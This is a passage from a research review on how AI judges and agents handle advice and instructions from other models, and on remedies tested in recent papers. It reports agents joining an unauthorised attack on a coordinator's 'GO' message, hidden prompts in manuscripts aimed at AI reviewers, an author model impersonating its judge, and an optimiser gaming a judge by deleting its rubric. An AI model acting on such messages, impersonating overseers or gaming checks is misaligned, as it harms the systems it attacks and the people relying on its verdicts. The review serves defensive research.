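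According to OpenAI's technical report, messages that led other models to deviate from their goal were among the causes of the incident. The company plans to train models to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

The agents may not have believed the coordinator had a right to give them orders. METR reports that agents joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their assigned tasks. Many were trying to get credit for tasks they couldn't complete honestly, so they may have followed the coordinator because its plans served that purpose. Either way, they accepted work that their principal had not authorised.

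None of these agents was acting as a judge, but a judge faces the same question when an adviser's message contains an instruction. If an adviser writes "Approve this program," that is a recommendation for the judge to assess, unless the judge's principal has authorized the adviser to give orders.

METR's sample can't show how common this failure is. It includes only agents that had used the message board, and many of them had impossible tasks. An estimate would also require knowing how often agents receive such messages and ignore them.

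### Papers with instructions for AI reviewers

The work under review can also contain instructions to the judge. Kenton and colleagues saw an author model learn during training to insert comments that impersonated the judge. People have tried something similar with scientific papers.

In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on a public preprint server. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examined 18 such manuscripts. Some of the hidden instructions were just requests for a positive review, while others set out a detailed framework for evaluating the paper. A researcher who hides such a framework is trying to supply the AI judge's criteria, and has the most to gain from choosing them.

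The paper rejects the defence that hidden instructions can catch reviewers who use AI when they shouldn't, because the instructions consistently served the interests of the authors who hid them. A trap only has to make the AI leave some harmless sign that it has read the text, so it doesn't need to ask for praise. The authors' motives probably varied, however, and some may have copied the text without thinking much about it.

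Publishers' rules on AI in peer review also differ. Elsevier bans it, while Springer Nature allows limited use if reviewers disclose it. A reviewer who uses AI despite a ban has a reason to conceal it, which makes it harder to find out whether the hidden text influenced a review.

The 18 manuscripts show that authors have tried to manipulate AI reviewers, but not how often they succeeded. They also don't show how common the attempts are, because an author can add the instructions to the version sent to reviewers and remove them before publication.

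## Remedies that have been tested

Word limits restrain the critic, and juries spread the decision over several models, but neither changes how a judge treats a particular piece of advice. When a remedy does change this, researchers have to test it with both good and bad advice, because a judge can resist bad advice just by keeping its initial verdict regardless of the advice.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested two remedies with both good and bad advice. The six models tested, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, were not told their adviser's aims.

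### An adviser that may be malicious

The models worked as agents on 24 tasks of three kinds. In some, the agent had to choose the best of four online listings for the same item, one of which was a scam. In others, it had to choose among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which safely fixed a security flaw. In the rest, it had to follow links between websites to find a safe download of a pirated game while avoiding real malware sites.

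GPT-5 acted as the adviser. It had the right answer, was instructed either to help or to mislead the agent, and sent a suggestion before each decision. The agent was told only that the suggestions came from an external adviser. One of the listings for a 1969 car was far cheaper than the others. When instructed to help, GPT-5 advised caution about the price, and when instructed to mislead, it presented the price as a bargain.

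Without an adviser, the agents succeeded 71.2% of the time. Malicious advice cut this to 30.6%, and benevolent advice raised it to 91.1%. Doing well unaided gave little protection against malicious advice. The correlation between success rates in the two conditions was only 0.28 across the 18 combinations of model and task, and it was not statistically significant.

Robinson and colleagues then asked the models to rate the advised action on a scale from −1 (would defeat the task's purpose) to 1 (the best possible action). The ratings averaged −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for benevolent advice. The researchers conclude that the models were able to evaluate the advice but didn't, because they trusted the adviser too readily.

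That is probably right for the code, where safe changes averaged +0.92 and harmful ones −0.32. It is less convincing for the websites, where even the best links averaged only +0.05. The averages also don't show individual mistakes, and a single mistake is enough for a model to install a virus.

### The vigilance harness

If models can evaluate advice but don't, software can make them do it. Robinson and colleagues built a "vigilance harness", a program that queries the model three times in separate contexts and then makes the choice itself.

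One query extracts only the recommended action from the advice. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without access to the advice, so the adviser's rhetoric can't affect the rating. A third chooses an action without access to the advice or the rating.

The harness then updates λ, its trust in the adviser, which runs from 0 to 1. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the probability that a benevolent adviser would give advice with rating v, and (1 − v)/2 as the probability for a malicious one. Bayes' rule gives a new estimate p that the adviser is benevolent, and the harness moves part of the way towards it:

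$$p = \frac{(1+v)\lambda}{(1+v)\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(p - \lambda)$$

The step size α was 0.5. When the advised action differed from the model's own choice, the harness followed the advice only if λ exceeded τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds on its own.

Suppose λ starts at 0.5 and the model rates the advised action at −0.6. Then p is 0.2, and λ falls by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.09, to 0.41. With a τ of 0.7, the harness ignores the advice and uses the model's own choice.

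For comparison, Robinson and colleagues also tried a simple warning. They told the agent that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that it should follow the recommendation only if it believed the recommendation was correct. The table shows how often the agents succeeded.

| Method | Malicious adviser | Benevolent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
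| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No adviser | 71.2% | 71.2% |

Under malicious advice, the harness added 36.4 points and the warning 18.1. Under benevolent advice, the harness cost 17.2 points and the warning 15.6.

### Is the harness more than a way of ignoring advice?

With the harness, a benevolent adviser raised success from 71.2% to 73.9%. The harness therefore kept only 2.7 of the 19.9 points that good advice had been worth. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many advisers are malicious. If that share is m, the harness does better than no remedy when

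$$36.3\,m > 17.2\,(1-m)$$

which requires m to be above about 32%. (The 36.3 is the difference between the rounded success rates in the table.)

A developer could also remove the adviser, which works better than the harness once more than about 39% of advisers are malicious. The harness is therefore the best of these options only in a narrow range, and its lead there is less than half a percentage point. The warning is never the best option, because it beats having no remedy only when more than 46% of advisers are malicious, and at that point removing the adviser works better than either.

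The threshold, τ, causes much of the problem. In the shopping and code tasks, the agent makes a single decision, so λ can rise from 0.5 only once, and a perfect rating of 1 raises it only to 0.75. With a τ of 0.7, the harness follows advice that differs from the model's own choice only if the rating is above about 0.89. With a τ of 0.75 or more, it never follows such advice.

Robinson and colleagues also tried a τ of 0.5, which makes the harness follow any first suggestion with a positive rating. On the shopping and code tasks, the agents then succeeded 57% of the time with a malicious adviser and 97% with a benevolent one, compared with 31% and 95% without a remedy. With this threshold, the harness did help the models tell good advice from bad, because it prevented much of the harm from the malicious adviser and kept the benefit of the benevolent one.

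But there were only 20 such tasks, and a threshold picked after seeing the results may do worse on new ones. On the four website tasks, the same threshold lowered success with a benevolent adviser to 33%, compared with 79% for agents without an adviser. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the sites were so obviously dangerous that the models rated every option poorly.

The harness depends on the model's own ratings, so it helps least when the adviser has knowledge the judge lacks. A judge that can't follow an unusual but correct proof will probably give a low rating to advice to accept it. Results from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game, are consistent with this. The models were worse at recognising harmful moves there, and the warning protected them better than the harness did.

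An adversary could also exploit the update rule by first making suggestions that the model rates highly. After three suggestions rated 0.8, λ reaches 0.85. A fourth rated −0.6 lowers it only to 0.77, which is still above a τ of 0.7, so the harness follows advice that the model considers harmful. Refusing any suggestion with a negative rating would prevent this, but it would also reject more good advice that the model misjudges.

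### Warnings

A warning doesn't give a judge any new way to tell good advice from bad. The warning in Robinson and colleagues' study prevented 45% of the harm from malicious advice but also removed 78% of the benefit from good advice, so it seems to have made judges more resistant to advice in general. In the code tasks, it added only 0.8 points under malicious advice. The instruction to demand evidence had a similar effect on Llama.

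*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about a very simple kind of advice, a previous judge's score. Eight judges scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note that the text was a revision and had earlier received a certain score. The researchers chose that score at random from below 4. The note lowered the average score given by seven of the judges, with the largest drop, 0.71 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

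On one summarisation task, the note lowered the score GPT-4.1 gave by 0.43 points. Telling the model to disregard earlier scores didn't help, since the drop was then 0.46. Telling it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring increased the drop to 0.63.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. On 219 messages, its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it saw a wrong label. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the model saw the label. But every label Kapetanovic and colleagues supplied in these tests was wrong, so a judge that ignored all labels would have benefited just as much.

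### Reaching a verdict before reading the advice

One remedy is to keep advice out of the judge's prompt so that it can't sway the judge. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant earlier scores rather than asking the judge to ignore them. In another test, they had GPT-4.1 label 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of the errors when it saw only the message, and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label.

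Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, used the same precaution when they had pairs of models discuss trivia questions. They had both models answer independently before talking, because a second model that saw the first one's answer before giving its own generally adopted it, even when it would have answered differently alone.

Reaching a verdict independently keeps the advice from influencing the judge, but to benefit from the advice, the judge has to consider it afterwards. Seeing its own verdict can then make the judge more or less willing to change its mind. A developer can avoid both effects by having a program compare the judge's verdict with the adviser's and request a fresh check of the disputed point when they differ. The check still has to be good enough to settle the dispute, and it won't catch a mistake that the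 judge and adviser share.

### Separating the fact-finder from the judge

In some systems, one model collects evidence and another gives the verdict. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines such a system for detecting illicit Bitcoin transactions. An investigating model gathered evidence. A judge saw that evidence and a risk score from a separate detector, then decided whether to flag the transaction.

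Chaughule and colleagues tested the judge by keeping the evidence identical and changing the detector's score from 0.10 to 0.90. In the test on real transactions, the evidence was a set of anonymous numerical features, and the system's normal prompt told the judge to match its verdict to the risk level. All four models flagged every transaction with the high score and none with the low one. When the evidence was readable descriptions of suspicious behaviour, the same change raised the rate of flags by 96 percentage points for a small Llama model but only 15 for a large one. Chaughule and colleagues point out that following the detector is reasonable when the judge can't read the evidence. But the small model also followed a wrong score in 96% of cases where readable facts contradicted it.

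They then hid the score from the judge. The small Llama model flagged everything. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model flagged 72% of legitimate transactions with a high hidden score and 37% of those with a low one. The Qwen model could still pick up traces of the score because the investigator had seen it. For example, the number of wallets the investigator looked up varied with the score. A classifier using only such traces could rank a random high-score case above a random low-score one 80% of the time.

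Separating the roles therefore works as intended only if the fact-finder is also unaware of the advice and the judge is able to use the facts. The Qwen model flagged 75% of the illicit transactions and 62% of comparable legitimate ones. The difference was not significant, and there were only eight illicit transactions.

Having a judge gather the facts itself is not enough either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives an example in which two judges each checked a database transfer and confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also read a false assessment from an "expert". It deferred to that assessment over its own findings and failed the transfer with a score of 0.70, while the other judge scored it 0.99.

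*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a more extensive separation in systems that improve their own prompts. In an early version, a model meant to improve a judge's instructions replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real verdicts had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder.

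In Wahi's later design, one model diagnoses failures and another drafts changes, but neither can apply them. A coordinating agent applies a draft only if a judge approves it and it passes fixed mechanical checks, which the judge can't override. Such a check would catch the missing rubric however persuasively a model argued for the change.

These checks limit the damage a mistaken judge can do, but they don't make it better at recognising good advice. The judge remains in the system because no mechanical rule can decide, for example, whether an instruction states a general principle or just fits one case. The model that drafts changes also retains the objections to its previous attempts, and Wahi acknowledges that it can learn to satisfy the judge instead of improving the prompt. The paper reports on practice without a controlled comparison, so it can't show how much each part of the design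 contributed.

### Marking where text comes from

A judge can use an adviser's record or incentives only if it knows which text the adviser wrote. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways the judge might know this: from a statement of origin in the text, from the text's position in the conversation (such as the place for a tool's output), or from authentication outside the text.

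Only authentication is secure against an adviser that can write anything. Suppose a judge gives extra weight to a calculator's results. If an adviser can write exactly what the calculator would have written, in the same place, no rule based only on the text can distinguish the two, and the adviser gets the extra weight. The author model that learned to impersonate its judge during training exploited this weakness. A developer can prevent such impersonation by having software record who sent each message and remove any imitation labels before the judge reads it.

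Even a genuine label doesn't show what the sender is entitled to do. Robinson and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent that, during the attack on Hugging Face, reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote, "Wow crucial: the GO authorization arrived!" and ran unauthorised code. An accurate label would have shown that the message came from another agent, but to act correctly, the first agent also needed a rule that other agents can't authorise an attack.

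Labels that identify advisers can help a judge tell good advice from bad if the advisers differ in reliability and the judge weighs their advice accordingly. Reliable labels would have done little for the small models that moved towards a predictor's answers despite having information that it was never right.

### Training models to accept and to resist

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried to train models to tell good advice from bad. They had two small models argue over trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn, and scored each reply by how many right answers it led to. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies. One version used only examples of resisting wrong answers, another used only examples of accepting right ones, and a third used equal numbers of both.

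The balanced version did best. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B ended with the right answer when another speaker challenged its position.

| Training | Started right, heard a wrong answer | Started wrong, heard the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Balanced training improved both results, which the model couldn't have done just by yielding more or less often. If every wrong final answer counts as a wrong choice between yielding and standing firm, the model's d', a measure of how well it distinguishes when to yield from when to stand firm, rose from about 0.4 to 1.3.

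Testing only for resistance to misinformation would have led to choosing the wrong model. When an adversary argued for misinformation, the model trained only to resist adopted it 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the balanced model and 61% for the untrained one. But in some training runs, the resist-only model learned to refuse to answer questions at all. On a separate set of trivia questions, its average accuracy before any challenge was 44%, compared with 73% for the balanced model.

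Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether a smaller balanced model switched answers. They could predict its choice 96% of the time from two numbers, the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had learned to compare the two answers against its existing knowledge, as people do when they check a message's content. Like the harness, this works only if the model can recognise the right answer when it is offered.

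Later work supports the case for balanced examples. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) built training sets with and without examples of accepting valid corrections, so that researchers could compare the two aims. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a single misleading signal lowered the accuracy of 23 models by an average of 17 points. After training on matched examples of helpful and misleading signals, two model families abandoned about half as many correct answers and maintained their accuracy with helpful signals.

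Other training has instead made models less likely to follow hints, whether right or wrong. One would expect this from consistency training, which rewards a model for giving the same answer with and without a hint in the prompt. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), models trained this way followed wrong hints much less often, but the influence of right hints fell by 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as that of wrong ones.

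All of this training used questions with short, known answers, so it doesn't show whether a model can learn to weigh a long critique of a program or proposal, where the critic may be right about one point and wrong about another.

### Deciding when to check

Checking takes time and money, so a judge also needs to know when checking is worthwhile. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested this on seven models in 324 simulated collaborations. At each of three stages, the model chose to rely on a partner, test it, help it or do something else. The rules specified every cost and probability, so the researchers could calculate the best choice.

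GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the scenarios. The other models often bought tests they didn't need. In one case, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 but reduced the expected loss by only 0.046. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of 32 scenarios where testing wasn't worthwhile. Of the 108 unnecessary tests across all models, 61 could not have improved the later decisions, whatever the result.

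In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also told the models the exact probabilities implied by the partner's record. This corrected some errors but caused new ones, so a judge that is given a critic's error rates may still not use them well.

Models in teams can have the opposite problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

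Single agents tended to favour catching cases. Programs written by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than those written by single agents, and programs written by teams of Opus 4.7 caught 36 points fewer. For two less capable models, the gap was five points or less. The Mythos teams ran the finished program on real data less often, and were less likely to fix it when they found that it was missing patients. Each programmer tended to stick to its assigned part of the work. Weak judges in the critique experiments similarly did less of their own checking because a critic was present.

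The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any file. Across five models, teams with this arrangement caught an average of 32 percentage points more cases than ordinary teams. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for the whole system's safety didn't reliably help. Adding reviewers didn't either, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

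Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it explain 84% of the gap between single agents and teams on this task. The estimate doesn't prove cause and effect, because the agents chose those behaviours themselves. The model that labelled the behaviours from the transcripts had also been shown each program's results, which could have influenced its labels. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap. All the teams used Anthropic models.

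A program can also catch more sepsis cases by treating more people, even if it gets no better at telling who is ill. Srinivasan and colleagues report that the programs differed mostly in how they traded safety against cost, so the higher share of cases caught isn't evidence of better diagnosis. The safety lead did get teams to test more and to find more of the harm their programs would cause. The safety document by itself did neither, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it just made the programmers more cautious.
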